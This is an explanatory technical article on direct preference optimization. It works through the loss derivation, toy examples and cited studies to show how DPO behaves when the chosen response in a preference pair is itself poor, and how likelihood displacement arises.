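# Direct preference optimization when the chosen response is itself poor

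## What is a preference pair, and how does DPO learn from one?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training makes the marked response more likely relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO does not use a separate scoring model, and it was still widely used in 2026.

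The preference label shows only which response was preferred, not whether it was good. A pair may contain an excellent answer and a decent one, or a bad answer and a worse one, and DPO applies the same formula in either case.

### Language models, fine-tuning and pairs

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, and researchers call the model being trained the policy. The probability of a whole response is usually tiny. For 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Logarithms are easier to work with because they turn the product into a sum, here 200 × ln 0.8, or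 about −44.6.

Before preference training, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses by raising their log-probability. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 such examples for its chat models. Its researchers had compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often competitive, which suggested that people's time might be better spent comparing answers than writing them. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model, and measures all changes in probability against it.

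A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Human annotators can decide which response is the chosen one. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from two variants of the model, and picked one. They also rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/ unsure".

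An AI model can do the judging instead, at much lower cost. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used dataset built this way. It contains 63,967 instructions, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored the four responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes how such scores become pairs. The top-scoring response is the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, is the rejected one. The pairs do not include the scores, so DPO treats a chosen response that averaged 2 the same way as one that averaged 5.

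Datasets also differ in where the two responses come from. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) distinguishes three common designs. In the first, both responses come from one model, and a reward model (a model trained to score responses) picks the better one. In the second, the responses come from two different models, and a reward model or an AI judge picks the better one. In the third, the developers know that one model is stronger overall and always mark its response as better, without comparing the individual responses. Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. Developers can reuse off-policy pairs for any later model without collecting new responses or judgements.

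### From comparisons to a loss

To learn from comparisons, DPO needs an assumption about how they arise. It takes one from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of 1952 for paired comparisons. Suppose every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l is then

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

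The function σ turns any number into a probability. Its input here is the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 give σ(1), about 0.73, as do rewards of 9 and 8. Equal rewards give σ(0), which is 0.5.

DPO also needs a statement of what a good policy would be, and here it borrows from RLHF. The policy should earn a high reward on average without moving far from the reference model:

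$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution:

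$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy π* gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove that this policy is optimal, we can combine both terms of the objective into a single average, the mean of r − β log(π/π_ref). Substituting the formula for π* turns this into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

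To see the effect of β, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, a moderate shift towards the better responses. With β = 0.1, the probability of the highest-reward response rises from the reference model's 0.1 to more than 0.999.

For a real model nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

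$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Put the policy under training, π_θ, in the place of π*, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference, and the result is the DPO loss:

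$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Training adjusts the policy to make the average of this loss over all pairs as small as possible.

A response's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A positive log-ratio means that the response has become more probable since training began. The log-ratio times β is the implicit reward, which DPO treats as the response's score. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss is −log σ(margin).

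At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss for any pair whatever is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose that some steps later one pair stands as follows, with β at 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper:

| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −42 | −38 | +4 | +0.4 |
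| Rejected response | −40 | −46 | −6 | −0.6 |

The margin is 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0, σ(1.0) is 0.731, and the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313. These small numbers correspond to large changes in probability. The chosen response is now about 55 times more probable than before, and the rejected one is about 400 times less probable.

Not all developers use the default β. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and chose 0.01 for both models they trained with DPO. At that value, the log-ratios in the table would give a margin of only 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, only slightly below the starting loss, so the policy would have to move much further from the reference model to bring the loss down.

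The gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the model's parameters, shows how the learning proceeds:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

Gradient descent on the DPO loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor σ(−margin) scales both pushes. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.27 when the margin reaches 1, so a pair has less influence as the policy gets better at separating its two responses. The two pushes act on the same parameters and can interfere, and the chosen response sometimes loses probability even while the loss falls. Researchers call this effect likelihood displacement.

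### Three senses of "poor"

Calling a chosen response poor can mean three different things.

The chosen response may be unacceptable in absolute terms because it is dangerous, abusive, or useless for what the person asked. Suppose someone asks how to read a partner's private messages and the response gives accurate instructions. Nobody should receive that answer, even though it is factually correct and may well be no worse than what a model without safety training usually writes.

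A response may also be factually wrong. For example, a pupil asks for a short account of the first Moon landing and gets four clear paragraphs that date it to 1968 instead of 1969. The account is harmless and still somewhat useful, and a small model may make such mistakes often.

Finally, a response may be worse than what the model itself usually writes. Suppose the response to a question about how to boil an egg is "Boil it for eight minutes." This is true and acceptable, but a model that normally gives timings for soft and hard eggs could get worse by imitating it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example. Suppose the chosen responses in a dataset tend to score 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6. If the model generally scores 9, training that makes the chosen responses more probable may make the model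 worse. For a model that usually scores 5, the same pairs would be an improvement. Whether a response is poor in this sense therefore depends on the model being trained, unlike the danger in the messages example and the error in the Moon landing example.

A chosen response is often poor in more than one of these senses. An invented dose for a medicine is wrong and dangerous, and it is also well below a capable model's usual standard. All three senses concern the quality of the chosen response itself. The quality gap is a separate measure of how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. The gap is the same whether the chosen response scores 8 and the rejected one 6, or the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 1.

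### Where poor chosen responses come from

Some pairs have a poor chosen response because the annotator had to pick one even when both were poor. Meta gave its annotators what *Llama 2* calls a "forced choice" between two responses, and for the safety data it also recorded whether each response was safe. It excluded pairs in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe. Of the remaining pairs, 18% had only a safe preferred response, 47% had two safe responses, and 35% had two unsafe ones, so the chosen response was unsafe in 35% of them. This figure is high partly because annotators were told to write adversarial prompts, meant to draw out bad behaviour, so it is a poor guide to ordinary requests. Meta used the pairs to train reward models, but DPO could use pairs in the same format.

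In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare responses to prompts spread over 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The responses came from models that had gone through SFT on a general instruction dataset; Ji and colleagues deliberately avoided the developers' own chat versions. The guideline required annotators to mark one response as safer even when both had the same level of harm. One of two seriously harmful responses can therefore be marked "safer", and anyone who trains on the preference alone, without the accompanying safety labels, cannot tell this pair from one whose preferred response is safe.

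Other projects let annotators decline to choose. The guideline in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgements, includes the option "Neither response is valid" for cases where neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer. It reserves this option for egregious failures, so annotators still pick a winner between two flawed but usable responses. Votes on Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models, give an estimate of how often people would want such an option. Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 17.0% were for "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. Visitors apply their own thresholds, and some are hard to please, but in about one comparison in six the person who asked found neither answer acceptable. A forced choice would have turned each of these comparisons into an ordinary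 preference pair.

Hard prompts have a similar effect. If a model solves a maths problem in one attempt out of five, two independent attempts are both wrong 64% of the time, and four are all wrong 41% of the time. When every attempt is wrong, even a careful judge who has to pick the best one will mark a wrong answer as chosen, though that answer is no worse than the model's usual output on the problem.

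A vague or incomplete prompt can also lead to a poor chosen response. In an August 2026 study, Lee and colleagues had an AI judge score 1,500 UltraFeedback instructions on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether the request has a well-defined answer. They sorted the instructions into high, middle and low quality, sampled up to 16 responses to each from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and scored the responses with a reward model. With 16 samples, the best response scored 0.150 on average for high-quality instructions and 0.128 for low-quality ones, while the worst scored 0.092 and 0.063. Weak instructions therefore lowered scores at both ends of the range, and sampling more responses did not close the difference at the top. Pairing the best response with the worst would still give a gap of 0.065 for weak instructions, compared with 0.058 for strong ones. A vague prompt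 can thus yield a pair with a clear winner that is weaker than the answer a better prompt would have produced.

Lee and colleagues have some evidence that the wording of low-quality instructions lowers response scores, not just the difficulty of the tasks. When GPT-4o rewrote weak instructions, the scores of both the best and the worst responses rose, most of all for the instructions that had started out worst. Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten instructions kept the core of the original task. However, the response scores come from a reward model, and in a small check on 30 examples, its choice of the better response matched the human majority only 71.4% of the time.

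The remaining source of poor chosen responses is age, because model developers keep using preference datasets long after the models that wrote the responses have fallen behind. UltraFeedback's 17 models date from 2023 or earlier. In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimated that about 80% of its winning responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released that year. The share would be at least as high for any stronger model.

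D'Oosterlinck and colleagues based the 80% estimate on the models' Arena ratings, not on comparisons of individual responses. A weaker model can still write the better answer to a particular prompt, especially when its answer has already beaten three others. In an experiment by Huang and Goyal, a reward model scored the response from Mistral-7B-Instruct higher than the one from the stronger Gemma-2-9B-IT in roughly 30% of pairs, which suggests how often this happens. The estimate is therefore a sign that most of UltraFeedback's winners probably fall below a newer model's usual standard, rather than a count of those that do.

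In 2026, Melikidze and colleagues still used the original UltraFeedback pairs as a baseline for DPO on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model more recent than any in the UltraFeedback pool. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score over four benchmarks by 0.037, from 0.506 to 0.543. The gain was 0.120 to 0.127 when the researchers used new responses to the same prompts, from a pool of 30 more recent open models, and selected pairs with a large predicted quality gap. When they applied the old UltraFeedback recipe to the new pool, the gain was 0.036, practically the same as with the original pairs. Newer responses alone therefore did not improve the average over the original pairs, and most of the extra gain came from how the researchers paired the responses.

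## Can DPO tell that the chosen response is bad?

DPO cannot detect from one pair that the chosen response is bad. The pair records only which of two responses a judge preferred, and the loss combines that preference with the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to each response. The policy needs comparisons with better responses to learn that the preferred one is poor, and the data contain none for many prompts.

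### Why the update ignores quality

Let m be the margin of a pair, so the loss is −log σ(m). The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), or −σ(−m). Because the reference model is frozen, the policy's parameters affect m only through β log π_θ(y_w | x) and β log π_θ(y_l | x). The chain rule then gives the DPO gradient from the previous section, where the weight β σ(−m) multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The judge's verdict affects this gradient only by determining which response is y_w.

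The weight depends only on the margin. A pair with an excellent answer and a good one therefore starts with the same weight as a pair with a dangerous answer and an even more dangerous one, and the weights stay equal as long as the margins do. The difference between the chosen and rejected responses' gradients varies from pair to pair because the texts differ, but it describes how the parameters affect the probability of each text, regardless of its quality.

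*Direct Preference Optimization* explains that the weight is largest when the implicit rewards wrongly rank the rejected response above the chosen one. It also reports that training without the weight can make a model degenerate. But a policy can rank two bad responses correctly, and the weight then shrinks just as it would for two good ones.

The loss also doesn't change if the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses shift by the same amount. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. For example, a policy that gives the two responses log-probabilities of −38 and −46 has the same loss as one that gives them −138 and −146. Once the margin is large, the gradient weight is close to zero, so training does almost nothing to bring either probability back up.

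### Training on one pair of bad answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a good one (G), a bad one (B) and a worse one (W). The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the only training pair, B is chosen and W is rejected. Suppose also that each response has its own adjustable score, called a logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all three exponentials.

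That total affects log π(B) and log π(W) equally, so it cancels in the gradient, which depends on the difference between them. Training on the pair therefore raises B's logit, lowers W's by the same amount and leaves G's unchanged. Suppose that, after many small steps, B's logit has risen by 1 and W's has fallen by 1. Before division by the total, B's share is now 0.3 × e, or 0.815, W's is 0.2 / e, or 0.074, and G's is still 0.5. These add up to 1.389, so the probabilities are about 0.36 for G, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for W. The good answer has lost more than a quarter of its probability, although it appeared in no training pair.

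The same change has the opposite effect on G if W was much more common than B at the start:

| | G | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First model, after training | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Second model, before training | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Second model, after training | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

G's probability moves in opposite directions in the two models because the total of the shares rises in one and falls in the other. Changing a logit by a fixed amount multiplies the response's share by a fixed factor, so it changes the total more when the response is common. In the first model, B's share grows by 0.515 and W's shrinks by 0.126, so the total rises and G's unchanged 0.5 becomes a smaller part of it. In the second model, B's share grows by 0.086 and W's shrinks by 0.284, so the total falls and G gains. If B's logit rises and W's falls by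 a very small amount a, the log-probability of G changes by −a(π(B) − π(W)). G therefore loses probability when B is currently more common than W and gains it when W is more common.

In the second model, raising the probability of B does not reduce the share of high-quality responses, because the probability that B gains comes from W. This qualifies an argument in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that DPO raises the probability of low-quality chosen responses, and argues that this "invariably decreases the share of high-quality responses" because probabilities sum to one.

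Morimura and colleagues' sensitivity analysis helps explain when the argument holds. If the chosen response is δ times as probable as the rejected one, a small DPO update changes the chosen response's probability by about δ times as much as the rejected one's. To derive this, they assume that the gradients of the two log-probabilities have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. They found both roughly true for 120 pairs of short continuations that GPT-2 large, a 774-million-parameter model, wrote for one prompt. They also note that δ tends to exceed 1 as training proceeds, which makes the quality of the chosen response more important over time.

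In the second model, for example, continued training raises G's probability to a peak of about 0.63, when B and W are equally likely, and then lowers it. G is back at 0.50 when B has risen to 0.45 and W has fallen to 0.05, and any further training on the pair makes G less likely than it was at the start.

### What the ideal solution would do

DPO is meant to approximate the policy that maximizes reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. To compute that policy for the example, give G, B and W rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and set β to 1. The ideal solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by the total, Z:

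$$Z = 0.5\,e^{2} + 0.3\,e^{0} + 0.2\,e^{-2} \approx 3.69 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 4.02.$$

The resulting probabilities are about 0.92 for G, 0.07 for B and 0.01 for W. B's probability should fall to a quarter of its original value even though B won the only comparison in the data, but training on the pair nearly doubled it.

A response's probability rises under the ideal solution only if exp(r/β) is greater than Z, which means

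$$r(x,y) > \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the example the threshold is 1.39. G's reward is above it and B's is well below. The threshold is never lower than the reference model's average reward, here 0.6, and it rises as β falls, from 0.72 at β = 10 to 1.93 at β = 0.1. At that point B would have to be almost as good as G to deserve any increase.

The threshold also depends on the model. Suppose a weaker model writes G only 2% of the time, B 58% and W 40%. With β = 1, its threshold is about −0.25, and the ideal solution raises B from 58% to 74%. This helps the weaker model because B is better than its usual answer. B is poor for the original model in the sense that it is worse than what that model usually writes, and the inequality defines this sense precisely.

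Whether B's probability should rise or fall depends on how B compares with the model's other likely answers, not on an absolute scale of quality. The information needed for that comparison is in β log Z, the term that cancels in the derivation of the DPO loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the ideal policy. If G, B and W had rewards of −98, −100 and −102 because all of them were dangerous, the ideal probabilities would still be 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, so even a perfect solution would not show that every available answer is unacceptable.

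### What one pair leaves open

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers B to W with probability σ(2), or 88%. Averaged over many such judgements, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is also 2. That fixes the ratio of B to W at (0.3/0.2) × e², about 11 to 1, and nothing else. The ideal policy has this ratio, but so do many others:

| | G | B | W | Margin | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
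| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ideal policy | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.82 |
| Policy after the logit changes above | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Another policy with the same ratio | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.05 |

The last three policies have exactly the same DPO loss, although one writes the good answer 92% of the time and another writes it 10% of the time. Training reaches the third policy if each response has its own logit. That policy's probabilities would be ideal if G's reward were −1, halfway between the rewards of B and W. Because no comparison involves G, training has in effect ranked the best answer between the two bad ones.

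Several papers describe this freedom more generally. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that the loss places only one constraint on two unknowns, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so both can shrink towards zero together and still satisfy it. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that any policy that minimizes the loss is one of a family of minimizers. Multiplying the probabilities of all responses in the data by a common factor, and distributing the remaining probability in any way over other responses, does not change the loss.

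Adding a good response to the data does not help if the pairs never rank it against the bad one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, give an example with three responses that score 9, 1 and 0. The data contain two pairs, in which the responses scoring 9 and 1 are each preferred to the one scoring 0. The DPO optimum gives the response scoring 0 no probability but can split the probability between the other two in any proportion, so a policy that nearly always writes the response scoring 1 can also be optimal. They propose including the scores in the training prompts.

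Guo and colleagues remove the freedom differently. They split the DPO loss into a part that rewards preferred responses and a regularizer that keeps the policy near the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes the regularizer only on the responses in the pairs. Extending it to every possible response determines all the probabilities, provided an optimum exists. The probabilities of responses that appear in no pair then all change by the same factor, and the probability of a response that wins its comparisons changes by a larger one. In the example, B would still gain relative to G, and training would still provide no evidence that B is bad.

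In RLHF, the penalty for diverging from the reference model applies to whatever the policy generates, including responses outside the preference data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares RLHF with DPO in a toy setting with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, could limit such shifts through its explicit penalty, even though its reward model also scored some responses outside the data too highly.

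A low DPO loss is weak evidence of a good model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). For DPO, how often the implicit rewards ranked pairs correctly had little or no correlation with how often the model's summaries won, and the training loss did not predict wins any better. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a similar theoretical point about preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy has shifted probability towards the preferred response relative to the other one. Both responses in such a pair may have become less probable, so high accuracy does not establish that the model's answers have improved.

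### A response's opponents decide its direction

The one-step theorem of Kim and colleagues shows how the choice of pairs affects individual responses by comparing two probabilities for a response y. The true win probability is the chance that a judge prefers y to another response, averaged over the responses it is paired with in the data. The model-implied win probability is the same average computed from the policy's implicit rewards. One gradient step on the DPO loss raises the probability of y if its true win probability is higher than the implied one, and lowers it if the true one is lower. The change is proportional to the gap between the two win probabilities and to how often y appears in the data.

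At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so every implied win probability is 0.5. If B is compared only with W, its true win probability is 0.88, and the model's probability of B rises. Against G, B would win only 12% of the time. If half its opponents were G and half W, its true win probability would be 0.5, and the first step would not change the model's probability of B. If three quarters were G, its true win probability would be 0.31, and the model's probability of B would fall. Under the theorem, a bad response can therefore lose probability even though some pairs mark it as chosen, but only if it is also compared with better responses often enough.

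The theorem predicts no change for a response that never appears in the data. This seems to conflict with the example, where G's probability fell from 0.50 to 0.36. However, the proof treats each response's score as moving separately and does not track the total that keeps the probabilities summing to one. In the example, G's logit does not change, and its probability falls only because that total changes.

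For a single response from a real language model, this difference is negligible. A text with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ can become many times more probable without noticeably lowering the probability of other texts. G, B and W are therefore best understood as kinds of answer, each covering many similar texts, and the example applies to real models only to the extent that training on one bad answer also makes similar answers more likely.

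Kim and colleagues have some evidence that training on one response also affects similar ones. For each of 64 prompts, they collected a chosen response, a rejected one, an unrelated one and a lightly edited version of the chosen one. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and the unrelated one hardly changed. The edited version also became noticeably more probable. When they trained on all the pairs at once, many chosen responses became less probable instead. They think this is partly because the update from one pair also affects responses with similar meanings in other pairs.

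### When chosen and rejected responses never overlap

So far the example has assumed that judges disagree about 12% of the time, so the loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin. But most datasets record only one verdict per pair. If that verdict is "B over W", the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and no finite margin minimizes it.

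*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes the DPO optimum without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. The optimal policy adjusts the reference probabilities according to the ratio of how often a response is chosen to how often it is rejected. This ratio is infinite for B, which is always chosen, and zero for W, which is always rejected. G is never chosen or rejected, so its ratio is zero divided by zero and the data place no limit on it.

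In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze the case where every pair is like this. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can adjust each response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum for any policy that drives the probability of every rejected response to zero and keeps that of every chosen response above zero by any amount. In the example, with W at zero, a policy that gives G a probability of 0.999 and B 0.001 is optimal, and so is the reverse. With more possible responses, an optimal policy could give almost all the probability to texts that no annotator saw, including nonsense.

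Raising β does not solve the problem. A larger β makes the policy move away from the reference model more slowly, but Fisch and colleagues show that the set of optimal policies is the same for every positive β.

They argue that the assumptions are closer to practice than they seem, since a typical dataset has one or a few judgements per prompt and a policy has billions of parameters. The standard UltraFeedback pairs fit this description, with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. But the result describes which policies are optimal, not which of them training approaches. If each response has its own logit, training on "B over W" leads towards a policy that almost always writes B. Real models share parameters across responses, and developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. The theorem shows that the loss alone does not prevent a bad outcome, so good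 results depend on the starting model, the path of training and the choice of pairs.

### What a comparison with the good answer would add

Suppose the data also contain the pair "G over B". At the first step, this pair pushes B's logit down and the other pair pushes it up by the same amount, while G's logit rises and W's falls. If G's logit goes up by 1 and W's goes down by 1, the probabilities become about 0.78 for G, 0.17 for B and 0.04 for W. B loses almost half its probability even though it is the chosen response in one of the two pairs.

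With many judgements on each pair, the extra comparison corrects the direction and also determines the exact probabilities. Judges prefer G to B 88% of the time, which sets the ratio of G to B at (0.5/0.3) × e², about 12 to 1. The first pair already set the ratio of B to W at 11 to 1. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the only solution is 0.92 for G, 0.07 for B and 0.01 for W, which is the ideal policy.

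*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) proves the general version. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and training reaches the optimum for every pair of responses to a problem, the implicit rewards equal the true ones up to a constant, and the policy is the ideal one. Not every pair has to be compared, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the responses. One stage of the paper's method compares the best of eight solutions to a maths problem with each of the other seven. These seven of the 28 possible pairs connect all eight solutions, and every pair includes the best one.

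Sampling responses from the model itself can also bring good answers into the pairs. When the original model in the example writes two different responses, one of them is G 81% of the time, and the other 19% of pairs are B and W. Over many such pairs, B's true win probability is 0.34, so the first step lowers the model's probability of writing B. The benefit depends on how often the model writes good answers. The weaker model, which writes G 2% of the time, would produce a pair of B and W more than nine times out of ten, and a larger dataset built the same way would have the same imbalance.

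*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting with a finite table of prompts and responses, that its algorithm, PEPO, comes close to the best policy given enough data that include the responses a good policy would often choose. That condition is much easier to meet than covering every possible response, but it still requires G to appear in the data, since the ideal policy writes G 92% of the time.

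DPO can make the best response the least likely, even when that response wins its comparisons, if the model cannot adjust each response's probability separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) demonstrates this with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0, whose probabilities all depend on one parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first response more likely and the second, the best one, less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best response the highest probability, 0.48. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only five for each pair that included the best one, the best response became the least likely, at 0.21.

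## Does training make a poor chosen response more likely or less likely?

Training can make a poor chosen response more likely or less likely. In the example with G, B and W, the probability of the bad chosen response B rose from 0.30 to 0.59. In real language models, chosen responses often become less likely on average, even when they are very good. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

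The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on 100 pairs. Over the run, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6, so the loss went down. Developers normally stop after a few epochs, but chosen responses commonly become less probable in ordinary runs too. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on this effect.

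### Why a fall requires shared parameters

In the example with G, B and W, each response had its own logit. A chosen response can't lose probability in that setting. If a small training step raises B's logit by a and lowers W's by a, the log-probability of B changes by

$$a\,\big(1 - \pi(B) + \pi(W)\big),$$

which is never negative. The chosen response can therefore lose probability only if some parameters affect several responses at once.

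A language model uses most of its parameters to turn the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Every possible next token has an output vector of the same length. The token's logit is the inner product of that vector and h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Updating the parameters that produce h can therefore change all the logits at once.

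Suppose there are three possible responses of one token each, with output vectors B = (1, 0.2), W = (1, −0.8) and Z = (0, 1.5). B is chosen, W is rejected, and Z appears in no pair. If h is (2.69, 0.69), the probabilities are 0.6 for B, 0.3 for W and 0.1 for Z. Suppose also that training can change only h. The gradient of log π(B) − log π(W) with respect to h is B − W, which is (0, 1), so every step increases only the second entry of h. Increasing that entry by 1 raises B's logit by 0.2, lowers W's by 0.8 and raises Z's by 1.5.

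| Distance moved along B − W | B | W | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

The difference between the log-probabilities of B and W grows by 1 for every unit moved, so the loss falls throughout. B gains a little at first, peaks at 0.62 and then declines, while Z keeps gaining. B and W have the same first entry, so subtracting W from B cancels that entry, which makes up most of B. The remaining direction, (0, 1), fits Z much better than it fits B.

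### What decides where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues analyze the same mechanism for real output vectors. They start with a single pair of one-token responses and let both the hidden state and the output vectors change. They prove that two things push the chosen token's probability down: a large inner product between the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, and probable tokens whose output vectors align with the difference between those two vectors.

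Both are present in the example. The inner product of B and W is 0.84, not much less than B's inner product with itself, 1.04. Z's inner product with B − W is 1.5, which the theorem multiplies by Z's current probability. The result is 0.15 at the start and 0.51 after one unit of movement, which helps explain why B rises before it falls.

Changes to the output vectors instead raise the chosen token's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state is fixed and only the output vectors can change, this probability never falls, just as with free logits. It can therefore fall only if changes to the hidden state lower it by more than changes to the output vectors raise it.

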